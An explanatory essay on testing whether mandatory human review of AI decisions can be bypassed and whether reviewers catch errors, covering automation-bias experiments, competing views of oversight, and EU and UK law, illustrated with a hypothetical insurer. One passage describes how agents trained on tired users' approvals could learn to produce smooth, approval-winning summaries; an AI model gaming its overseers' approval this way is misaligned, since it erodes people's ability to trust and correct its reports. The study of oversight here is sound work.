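# Testing that human review of AI decisions cannot be skipped and that reviewers catch errors

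## How a mandatory human review works and how it fails

In a mandatory human review, a computer system proposes a decision and a person must examine the case before the decision takes effect. Banks use it for loans, public agencies for benefits, employers for job applications and insurers for medical claims. It is also used in ordinary office work. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions that Amazon reportedly requires junior and mid-level software engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for changes made with AI help. Some organisations adopt such a review because a law requires it, and others because it seems sensible to combine a machine's speed with a person's judgement.

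Mandatory human review rests on the assumptions that people review decisions well and that the software releases no decision until a person has reviewed it. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) points out that a human in the loop helps only if people are effective and consistent reviewers, and that they sometimes are not. Both assumptions can be tested, though by quite different methods.

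### One case from recommendation to action

A hypothetical insurer uses an AI tool to read requests for treatment and propose whether to approve or refuse each one. The tool handles 1,000 cases a day and is wrong in 5% of them, so on an average day 50 patients would get the wrong answer if nobody intervened. A proposal is wrong if a panel of experienced clinicians, with the whole file and enough time, would have decided otherwise.

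A physician asks the insurer to pay for an MRI scan of a patient's lower back. The tool proposes a refusal because the patient has not yet tried physiotherapy. This is the **recommendation**, the AI system's proposed decision on a case before a person has acted on it. It comes with a stated confidence of 90%. How reliable that figure is depends on the tool's **calibration**, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of cases in which the system is right. A well-calibrated tool is right in about nine of every ten cases to which it attaches 90% confidence. This recommendation is one of the wrong ones, because on page four of the notes the physician recorded new weakness in the patient's left leg, which justifies an immediate scan under the insurer's own policy.

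The case now joins a queue. A **review gate**, a software check, holds the refusal letter until a valid reviewer decision on that case is on file. A decision is valid only if the reviewer has the authority to make it and it concerns the case as it now stands. For example, a decision made yesterday, before the physician sent further notes, should not release the letter. Any path by which the recommendation takes effect without a valid decision is a **bypass**, whether or not somebody built it on purpose.

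The **reviewer**, who must decide on the case before the decision takes effect, opens the case on a screen. The simplest layout shows the proposed refusal at the top with a confirm button beside it. A **delayed display** shows her the case first and the recommendation only after a wait or after she has entered her own judgement. This can serve as a form of **cognitive forcing**, which is any interface step that makes the reviewer think about the case before accepting a recommendation. A **dwell time** is a cruder measure that sets a minimum time, say 30 seconds, for which the case must stay open before she can decide, but she may not spend that time reviewing it.

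If she reads page four and approves the scan, her decision differs from the recommendation and is an **override**. The insurer may require a **rationale**, the reason a reviewer records for a decision, through a **hard stop**, a step that blocks her work until she completes it. The software then saves her decision to a record. During execution, another program sends the letter and passes instructions to the payment system.

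The insurer can also test how well she catches wrong recommendations by mixing **seeded cases**, which have known answers, in with the real ones in her queue. Over many such cases, her **hit rate** is the share of wrong recommendations she rejects, and her **false alarm rate** is the share of right ones she rejects. If the insurer's reviewers have a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 2%, then on an average day they catch 30 of the 50 wrong recommendations, miss 20, and overturn 19 of the 950 right ones. That makes 39 wrong decisions, compared with 50 if the tool had decided alone.

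### Four failures

If the patient with the weak leg receives a refusal letter, any of four faults could have caused the refusal or left the insurer unable to explain it, and the patient cannot tell which.

| Failure | How it could happen at the insurer | What kind of test looks for it |
|---|---|---|
| The action runs without a review | A nightly job releases every case older than 48 hours, reviewed or not | Software test: try each route to the letter and payment programs with an unreviewed case |
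| The reviewer approves without checking | She confirms the refusal from the summary and never opens page four | Experiment with people: give reviewers cases with known answers, some with wrong recommendations |
| The reviewer disagrees but cannot make the disagreement count | Her approval waits for a supervisor's signature that never comes, or a later data transfer restores the refusal | Software test: follow an override through to the letter. Monitoring in use: count the overrides that reviewers begin and abandon |
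| The record cannot show afterwards what happened | The log holds "reviewed: yes" but neither the recommendation she saw nor the time she took | Software test: rebuild finished cases from the record alone. Monitoring in use: look for gaps |

A good result on one of these tests is no evidence about the others. A system can send every case to a reviewer who confirms every decision, and even a careful reviewer cannot catch errors in cases she never sees.

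Monitoring in use takes little effort, but organisations are tempted to read too much into the results. If the insurer's reviewers override 1% of recommendations, they make ten overrides a day. The tool makes 50 wrong recommendations a day, so at least 40 errors get past them. This follows only because the example assumes the tool's error rate, which a real insurer would have to estimate. An override rate of 5% would look much better but prove little, because the count doesn't show whether the 50 recommendations the reviewers overrode were the wrong ones.

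One failure can also cause another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They corrected fewer of the erroneous suggestions when a correction took extra effort. At the insurer, an override form with six compulsory fields might therefore make reviewers appear not to check, when some of them did notice an error but chose not to fill in the form.

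### Automation bias and complacency

Most of the research concerns reviewers who approve without checking. The usual explanation is **automation bias**, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself, even when the recommendation is wrong. For example, a reviewer might confirm the refusal of the scan because the tool is nearly always right.

Complacency is reduced attention to a system that has seemed reliable, and it does harm when the system gives no signal. Suppose the insurer's tool normally flags missing test results but fails to flag one, and the reviewer misses it because she has stopped checking for herself. Researchers call this an omission error, in which someone misses a problem that the automation failed to flag. In a commission error, someone acts on a wrong instruction from the automation. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*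 (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, found the literature divided on whether automation bias and complacency are separate psychological phenomena, and it uses the two terms interchangeably. Testers should probably still treat them separately, because seeded cases with wrong recommendations will not show how reviewers cope with missing warnings.

People can also rely on AI too little, and this is sometimes the more common error. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the West Point military academy. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, and both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The degree of automation bias depends on the task and the people.

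### The flight-simulator experiments

The early experiments come from aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the best known in 1999, and *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes the set-up in detail. Eighty undergraduates, tested individually on a simplified flight display, used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could err but that the gauges and map were always right. Of the 100 events in a session, the aid failed to announce six and gave directives that contradicted the instruments on six others.

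Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong directives, even though the correct reading was on their screens, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described the gap as a cause for alarm about cockpit design. But the students with the aid did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for those without it. They gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked, and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. If the aid had failed more often, they could have done worse overall.

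The result for missed events is strong because a group without the aid handled the same events and missed almost none. The result for wrong directives has no such comparison because the unaided group had no directives to follow. A student who has ten seconds to answer a gauge while steering is also in a quite different position from an insurance reviewer who has a file and several minutes. In a later experiment in the series, adding a second crew member made no significant difference to either kind of error.

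### The trial with physicians

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a single-blind randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, run between June 20 and August 15, 2025. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using language models and judging their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult conventional reference sources and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The 22 physicians in the control group got the model's recommendations unmodified and free of error. For the 22 in the treatment group, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know the group assignments scored the answers for the accuracy of the proposed diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next diagnostic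 steps.

The control group scored 84.9% on average and the treatment group 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval in the preprint, 8.3 to 19.7). For the first-choice diagnosis alone, the adjusted difference was 18.3 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants in either group consulted the model. Including participants who didn't consult it, and the three cases with sound advice, presumably reduces the average difference, so the effect on a physician who reads a wrong recommendation is probably larger than 14 points. However, the sample is small and comes from one country, and half the advice in the treatment group was wrong, ten times the rate at the invented insurer.

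The trial may show only the effect of wrong information, whatever its source. A physician who read a misprinted textbook or asked a mistaken colleague might have lost just as many points. *Trust or Verify?*, the registered protocol, treats a larger gap in scores as a sign of stronger automation bias, which assumes it mattered to the physicians that the advice came from a machine. The trial also had no group working without advice, so its 14-point gap combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice, and the trial cannot show how much each contributed.

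The same difficulty affects a more dramatic result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. No reader saw the same wrong suggestion attributed to a person.

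In an earlier experiment, *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays each, six with accurate diagnostic advice and two with inaccurate advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but it was labelled as coming from an AI system for a randomly chosen half of the participants and from an experienced radiologist for the rest. Inaccurate advice sharply lowered accuracy under both labels, and the label had no significant effect. The radiologists in the sample rated the advice labelled as AI as poorer in quality but relied on it as much as on the advice labelled as human.

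This is good evidence for the sceptic, but it is not conclusive. Among physicians who were not radiologists, the estimated effect of the label was fairly close to significance (p = 0.081), so the study could have missed a modest difference. A follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, used only correct advice and found the highest accuracy when the advice had both an AI label and a marking on the image. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) surveys earlier experiments and calls the influence of the source unsettled.

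To tell the two accounts apart, a study would have to present the same wrong recommendation under different labels and include a group that receives no recommendation. The insurer could do this with a few hundred closed requests for which a panel has settled the right answers. Some reviewers would decide unaided, some would see recommendations labeled as the tool's, and some would see the same text labeled as a senior colleague's. If wrong advice causes as many errors under either label, wrong information is enough to explain them. If it causes more under the tool's label, the belief that it came from a machine also contributes. The study should also log whether each reviewer opened the pages that contradict the recommendation, because a reviewer who reads page four and judges the weakness too slight has made an ordinary mistake rather than skipped part of the review.

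The cause of the reviewers' mistakes matters to the insurer when it chooses a remedy, though it makes no difference to the patient waiting for a scan. A warning to distrust the tool can help only if the reviewers made those mistakes because they trusted it.

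## Four views of what makes human review a safeguard

The insurer can fail its patient in four ways, and people who write about human review disagree over which matters most. Some would start with the software and others with the reviewer. A third group doubts that reviewers can do the job at all, and a fourth thinks organisations ask them to do it too often. The groups overlap, but each would want different evidence before calling the review a safeguard.

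### Enforcement

Security engineers and compliance guides start from the observation that people will sooner or later skip any step they can skip. This doesn't require bad intentions. At the insurer, a manager might release routine cases without review to clear a backlog before a holiday, and then nobody remembers to switch the review back on. Even if the staff follow a written policy in 99% of cases, ten of the insurer's 1,000 daily decisions still take effect unreviewed. The software therefore has to guarantee the review, because a review gate works the same way however busy the staff are.

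Their model is access control, the part of a computer system that decides who may see or change what. A bank's software checks every request for access to an account, rather than relying on clerks to stay out of other people's accounts. Security engineers call this principle complete mediation. At the insurer, it would mean that the recommendation could lead to a letter only through a recorded reviewer decision, and that no configuration setting, programming interface or administrator's account could bypass that step.

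Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, reprinted in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025), covers human oversight of high-risk systems. Its fifth paragraph applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. The organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A programmer can enforce this rule with a gate that blocks action until the match is confirmed. Article 14 also calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which a programmer cannot write a check for.

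People who hold this view accept as proof a list of every route by which a recommendation can take effect, and a record of testers failing to get an unreviewed case through any of them. The result is unusually clear, since the letter either went out or did not, and the insurer can rerun the tests whenever it changes the software. But a gate can check only that an authorised person clicked "confirm" on the current version of the case, not whether she read page four. Defenders of enforcement can answer that they never promised this, and that bypasses also reduce the number of errors good reviewers catch. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 cases skip the queue, and errors are equally common in skipped and reviewed cases. The reviewers then see 45 of the 50 wrong recommendations and catch 27. They catch 60% of the errors they see, but protect only 54% of the patients who received a wrong recommendation.

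### Performance

Other writers reply that a required review does not help patients if the reviewer approves everything. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns American policymakers not to mistake human presence for human judgment. He wants agencies to test whether officials can still detect a system's failures after repeated exposure to it. He uses the term "procedural theater" for reviews too thin to protect anyone.

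In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the view that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions.

| Condition | Definition | How the insurer's reviewer could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can make a sufficient difference to the relevant part of the world | She approves the scan, but a later data transfer restores the refusal |
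| Epistemic access | She has sufficient knowledge of the situation in which she decides | She has two minutes for the file and never reaches page four |
| Self-control | She can choose any course of action open to her and carry it through | The work is so dull that she cannot keep her mind on it |
| Fitting intentions | Her intentions suit her role | Her bonus depends on the number of refusals |

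Sterz and colleagues add that the first three conditions also make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. If the insurer gives its reviewer too little time to find the note about the weak leg, she lacks epistemic access and, on this account, isn't morally responsible for the refusal, even if her name is in the log.

The definitions deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is sufficient, because a factory robot and a university admissions tool call for different things and because effectiveness is treated as a matter of degree. Under these definitions, an overseer knows enough if she knows enough to achieve her objectives. An auditor therefore can't judge sufficiency from a job description and has to find out whether reviewers catch errors. The four conditions are probably most useful afterwards, for working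 out why a hit rate is low. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts the conditions and adds ideas from the psychology of work, on the ground that designers may not be able to stop people with bad intentions but can make the job more motivating.

Reviewers can also do damage. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for effective oversight, includes the risks of human intervention among those that oversight should reduce. At the insurer, a tester therefore has to report the false alarm rate as well as the hit rate.

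Langer and colleagues describe a range of methods an auditor could use to check any of this, from checklists to empirical tests. A checklist turns each legal requirement into an item to tick. Their examples include whether the overseer has had adequate training, whether she has been told about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. The method is cheap and familiar to auditors, but an organisation can satisfy every item while its reviewers catch no errors. An auditor could also keep adding items, such as another skill the overseer should have or another limit on her working hours, and it is unclear how often to repeat the check.

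*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 14 into questions about hiring software built on language models. One is whether overseers can adjust a ranking outside predefined exceptional cases, which a firm could answer by trying to adjust one. Another is whether overseers know what risks automation bias poses to applicants, which a firm could answer by pointing to a slide in a training course.

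In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Researchers can also compare several designs of the review. Langer and colleagues think only this kind of test shows that oversight works, but they acknowledge its difficulties. An organisation needs people who can run and interpret user studies, a result from one setting may not hold in another, and a reliable conclusion often takes several studies. It is also unclear whether every software update or change of staff calls for a new test. Some goals have no agreed right answer to test against. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once.

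They suggest combining the methods, for instance by running an empirical test where a checklist gives an unclear result. This would save money, but an insurer with perfect paperwork would get a clear checklist result and not be tested, even if its reviewers confirmed every AI decision. It seems better to decide when to test based on the harm an undetected failure could do.

People who hold the performance view would accept a hit rate and false alarm rate, measured under ordinary working conditions, as evidence that review is a safeguard, but they haven't agreed on what rates are good enough. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) says rubber-stamping is not meaningful oversight, but acknowledges that there is no ground truth for "safe enough". The insurer's reviewers do better than the tool alone, but nobody knows how many errors they would make without it.

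### Scepticism

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) sees the missing comparison as part of a larger problem, which is that governments have made human review a safeguard without checking that people can do it. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, a restriction an agency can avoid by adding a person who approves everything. Another 14 rely on officials' discretion to overrule the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. Green concludes from the research that people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, and that neither explanations nor training fixes this.

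Green also gives a reason to expect human review to fail. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making them. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a reviewer who makes more mistakes than the tool can still catch some of the tool's mistakes if hers are different. For example, a clinician can easily understand the physician's note on page four once she has found it. Whether reviewers know when to trust themselves over the tool is an empirical question, and Green accepts that better design could bring some improvement.

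Green's second criticism is that the promise of human review leads people to accept bad systems. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, in sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence in that case because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that if a score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it may, the court should have asked whether it was good enough. He thinks officials who would trust an algorithm only if people frequently overrode it should improve it or stop using it. He would also object to some systems even if their reviewers made no mistakes. If the insurer's own policy excluded scans that patients need, reviewers who applied it correctly would refuse those scans too.

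Reviewers can also take the blame for other people's choices. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. Green points out that the police leadership and the vendors had chosen the system, which the chief himself admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a **moral crumple zone**, the person nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over, and the technology appears sound. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that should have helped to cool the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of a critical water level, and managers had ignored long-standing trouble with the filters,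 but the press blamed human error.

Elish's remarks on certification matter most for testers. Under certification standards, an aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If a bad handover then causes a crash, only the pilot can have failed. Similarly, once the insurer's review gate has passed every bypass test, a wrongful refusal could look like the reviewer's fault, even if she had two minutes for the file. Elish asks how certification could cover the interaction between people and machines, so she would presumably want the reviewer and the software tested together.

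Her concept covers public perceptions of blame but not legal liability, and she doesn't think every automated system creates a crumple zone. For example, the press blamed the computer when the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Unfair blame also doesn't show that reviewers catch few errors, because they could catch most of them and still be blamed for the rest.

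Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, extend the sceptical case to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own. Users approve one request after another until they stop paying close attention, and they lose practice at the task they are supposed to judge. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in. The paper concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". It also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as evidence of success and train on them, tired users who approve smooth summaries will teach the agent to produce more such summaries. The same could happen with the insurer's tool if its developer retrained it on the decisions that reviewers confirmed.

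They want organisations to support oversight, not drop it. Their remedies include regular practice without AI, rotation between tasks, and an end to productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, adds that agents act so fast and across so many systems that a small mistake can cascade.

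The insurer's reviewer has an easier job than this, because she examines one finished recommendation. Some of the evidence for declining skills also comes from self-reports and early findings, as Mitchell and colleagues partly acknowledge. But if they are right, a reviewer who passes a test in January may fail it in December. They would accept only repeated measurement that uses planted errors and tracks how review times and overrides change.

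Green, too, argues against simply removing human oversight. He wants agencies to presume that it doesn't work until they can show that it does. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use in writing and run experiments, ideally with laypeople first and then with the officials who will use it. The experiments would have to show that people can oversee the algorithm and that it improves their decisions. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, and the agency would keep monitoring afterwards. A private insurer has no elected body to approve its plan, but a regulator could do so.

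### Cost

People concerned about the demands on reviewers' attention agree that human review can protect patients, but object to reviewing every case. Companies that sell AI systems often take this view. Omdena's *Human Oversight in AI*, a vendor's guide, warns that with too much review "automation dies in a queue of approvals". Vendors have an interest in fewer approvals, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks from AI, comes to a similar conclusion. It favours limiting what a system may do without further authorisation, rather than manually reviewing every action, so that reviewers can concentrate on the decisions with the greatest potential impact.

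Delay itself does harm. The patient with the weak leg needs her scan at once, and a correct approval may come too late if it spends three days in a queue. People may also work around compulsory steps, as when a supervisor lends out a login to clear the backlog or a reviewer types a full stop into the rationale field. And a reviewer may overturn a correct recommendation. Green himself writes that too much human involvement could make decisions worse when they need little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy.

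The insurer's figures show how strong this case can be. Suppose the insurer could pick out the 200 riskiest of its 1,000 daily cases, and these contained 35 of the 50 errors. If reviewers examined only those cases, with the same hit rate of 60% and false alarm rate of 2%, they would catch 21 errors, miss 14 and overturn about three right recommendations. With the 15 errors in unreviewed cases, that makes 32 wrong decisions a day, compared with 39 when reviewers examine every case, and they would review only a fifth as many cases. The total falls because reviewers would overturn about 16 fewer right recommendations, but they would also catch nine fewer errors. Selective review therefore looks less favourable if a missed error does more harm than a mistaken override.

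This approach depends on sorting the cases well. Sterz and colleagues describe one method, conformal prediction, in which the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set holds only one answer, it takes effect automatically; otherwise, a person chooses among the answers. But the guarantee applies to cases on average, so it does little to protect a patient whose case the system gets wrong with high confidence. The tool assigned 90% confidence to its recommendation to refuse the scan, so a rule that sent only lower-confidence recommendations to a reviewer would have let the letter go out unreviewed.

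People who hold this view would accept a comparison of the whole process with and without a compulsory step, as long as it counted delays and workarounds as well as errors.

### Where the views part

Part of the disagreement is about the burden of proof. Green and the performance writers would run similar experiments, but if the reviewers failed, a performance writer would redesign the review and Green would keep the algorithm out of use. Experiments can't settle which response is right. Legislators have to decide whether a person's presence is enough or whether the review must work. Most of the other disagreements are about facts that tests can establish.

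The case for enforcement depends on whether testers can find every way around the review, including unintended ones. Even a review that can't be skipped helps the patient only if the reviewer can overturn the recommendation and her decision still stands when the letter goes out. Otherwise she has what Sterz and colleagues call a "pseudo-option", like a stop button that doesn't work. The camps disagree more sharply about whether reviewers should have to give reasons for overrides. Auditors want the reasons for the record, but Sterz and colleagues warn that an overseer who has to file a report after each override may let a recommendation stand because she doubts she can explain her objection well enough.

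Selective review needs the system's stated confidence to be accurate, but showing that figure to the reviewer may not help her. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people record their own view before they see the system's, and Green calls the idea promising. This step slows every case, so it has to prevent enough errors to justify the delay. To find out whether it does, the insurer would need seeded cases and records of review times. Mitchell and colleagues propose both, but they worry that employers will use the data for surveillance, and that the figures will stop measuring good review once they become targets. The dispute over the burden of compulsory steps is about whether they prevent more harm than they cause, which researchers can examine through trials of hard stops.

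## What the law counts as human review

In most places, an insurer would need to do more than show every case to a reviewer to meet the legal requirements. The European, British and American rules on human review require the reviewer to take a real part in the decision, and several specify the powers and training she must have. But none of the rules discussed here requires reviewers to catch a minimum share of errors, and only the EU's AI Act defines the purpose of the review as reducing harm. Under the others, an organisation could probably comply by showing that its reviewers consider each case properly, even if they catch few errors.

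### The EU AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. In the running example, the software company that built the tool is the provider and the insurer is the deployer. If the tool counts as high-risk, Article 14 obliges the provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider can build safeguards into the tool, specify safeguards for the insurer to put in place, or both. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*).

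Article 14(4) lists five things that the provider must enable these people to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. It doesn't prescribe how, so the last two columns below give only examples.

| Point | What the reviewer must be able to do | What the provider could build | What the insurer could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions | Accuracy figures for each type of request, and alerts when results change suddenly | Train reviewers on the figures and give them time to follow up alerts |
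| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Instructions and a screen that remind her of it | Keep her workload low enough for her to act on the reminder |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | An explanation of what "90% confidence" means | Check that reviewers have understood it |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | An override button that changes the letter | Give her the authority to press it |
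| (e) | Intervene, or halt the system in a safe state | A stop control that keeps pending letters from going out | Decide who may use it and rehearse its use |

An auditor can check points (d) and (e) by using the controls and seeing which letters go out. For points (a) and (c), the auditor could ask reviewers to explain a few recommendations and say when the tool tends to be wrong. Point (b) is much harder to check.

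The two-person rule in Article 14(5) requires two people to verify a biometric match separately. A record showing that each person decided before they could see the other's decision would be better evidence of this than two names in a log, because the second person named may simply have agreed with the first.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The technical standards were also unfinished when Langer and colleagues reviewed them in 2025. The researchers mention a Trustworthiness Framework from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, and ISO/IEC 42105, an international standard that was then a committee draft. They warn that without concrete, testable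 standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, especially if auditors let an organisation justify its choices afterwards.

### The duty to "remain aware"

Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14(4)(b) is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It requires the provider only to enable overseers "to remain aware" of their tendency to over-rely on the system, and it requires no one to reduce that bias. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to notify, which a paragraph in the user manual would satisfy.

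Laux and Ruschemeier reject that reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and nobody can tell whether a warning contributes to that without checking whether it worked. If reviewers still follow wrong recommendations out of habit, that could be evidence of a breach. One objection is that the text mentions only enabling awareness, and that a software company cannot control how tired a reviewer is. Laux and Ruschemeier accept that workload and working conditions are up to the deployer. They therefore argue that Article 26(2) should oblige the deployer to address the causes of bias within its control. They call this interpretation plausible, but Article 26(2) doesn't mention automation bias, and a court may read it more narrowly.

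Awareness also seems unlikely to help much. The physicians in the Pakistani trial did badly when given wrong advice, despite their training. The training clearly wasn't enough, though the trial cannot show whether it helped at all, because no group skipped the course.

Even if a court accepted the stricter reading, someone would still have to prove that automation bias had occurred. A legal case usually concerns one decision or a few, and a single wrongful refusal could just as easily be an ordinary mistake. Re-running the insurer's review as an experiment would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists, who could examine what the organisation told its reviewers about the bias and look for suspicious time stamps. The outcome could therefore depend on the insurer's records, and an insurer that kept few of them would struggle to defend itself.

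For some decisions, nobody can say for certain what an unbiased reviewer would have done. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example about hiring, in which a provider states that its tool selects candidates from minority groups at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Ten women and ten men apply, and the tool proposes interviewing three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which falls below the provider's standard, but one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer might reasonably accept the list, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on such ratios. The insurer's task is easier because a panel of clinicians can usually settle whether a scan was justified.

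Point (b) is also one-sided because it covers people who trust a system too much, but not those who reject good recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a provider could therefore have an incentive to make overseers too suspicious. At the insurer, this would raise the false alarm rate, and some patients would lose scans that the tool had rightly proposed to approve. The one-sidedness may be deliberate, since legislators may have preferred human errors to a shift of power towards machines.

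Article 14 does not cover some systems that affect people's lives. Under Article 6(3), a provider can assess its own system and conclude that it poses no significant risk, for example because it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may still over-rely on such a system. The exception assumes that the human review works, but Article 14 does not require providers of exempt systems to make it work.

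They would like the harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that providers have to keep up with it. They suggest the best standard might require experiments on each oversight arrangement, but they doubt legislators or standards bodies would impose that cost on every high-risk system. A checklist verified by psychologists would be cheaper.

### Decisions based solely on automated processing

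The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions about people that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The restriction doesn't apply if a person takes a real part in the decision. A court therefore has to determine who made the decision, and a reviewer can count as having made it even if their judgments are inaccurate.

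*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists three exceptions that allow an organisation to decide by machine alone: a contract makes this necessary, the law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for health data, which requires explicit consent or a substantial public interest. The insurer's tool reads medical notes, so if the human review were a sham, the insurer could not easily rely on an exception.

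European data protection authorities' 2017 guidelines required human involvement to be meaningful, "not a token review". The British regulator agreed, and Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises its advice that reviewers should check a recommendation and not apply it routinely. This leaves open how to tell whether a reviewer who nearly always agrees with the system has considered each case. Laux and Ruschemeier think outsiders can almost never prove that a human made a decision.

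The EU Court of Justice made the question harder in December 2023 with its SCHUFA judgment (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency whose scores lenders use to decide on loans. The court held that the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Laux and Ruschemeier read the judgment to mean that a score can count as an automated decision even if the person responsible for the loan has both formal and substantive power to decide otherwise. They conclude that an organisation could comply with the AI Act's provisions on awareness and oversight and still make automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

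If they are right, a working override button isn't enough evidence of human review. Reviewers who confirm 99% of recommendations may have read each file and agreed, or may have relied on the tool's answer. The earlier experiment on closed requests, in which some reviewers decide unaided, could help distinguish these cases. If the unaided reviewers approved many scans that their colleagues had refused on the tool's advice, the tool was determining those outcomes. Courts have not required this experiment, and it is uncertain how far a judgment about credit scores applies to a reviewer who has the whole file.

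In April 2023, before the SCHUFA judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers' claims that Uber had deactivated their accounts automatically. Uber said its employees had been involved in the decisions, but the court was not convinced that their role was more than symbolic. An organisation in Uber's position would need records of what its employees examined and what they could change.

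In a more recent and simpler Uber case, the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824.99 million in August 2026 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The French regulator, CNIL, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber has appealed. Because the authority found no human intervention at all, the fine gives little guidance on how much review would have been enough, although Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* reports the authority's view that a review must be effective and capable of changing the outcome.

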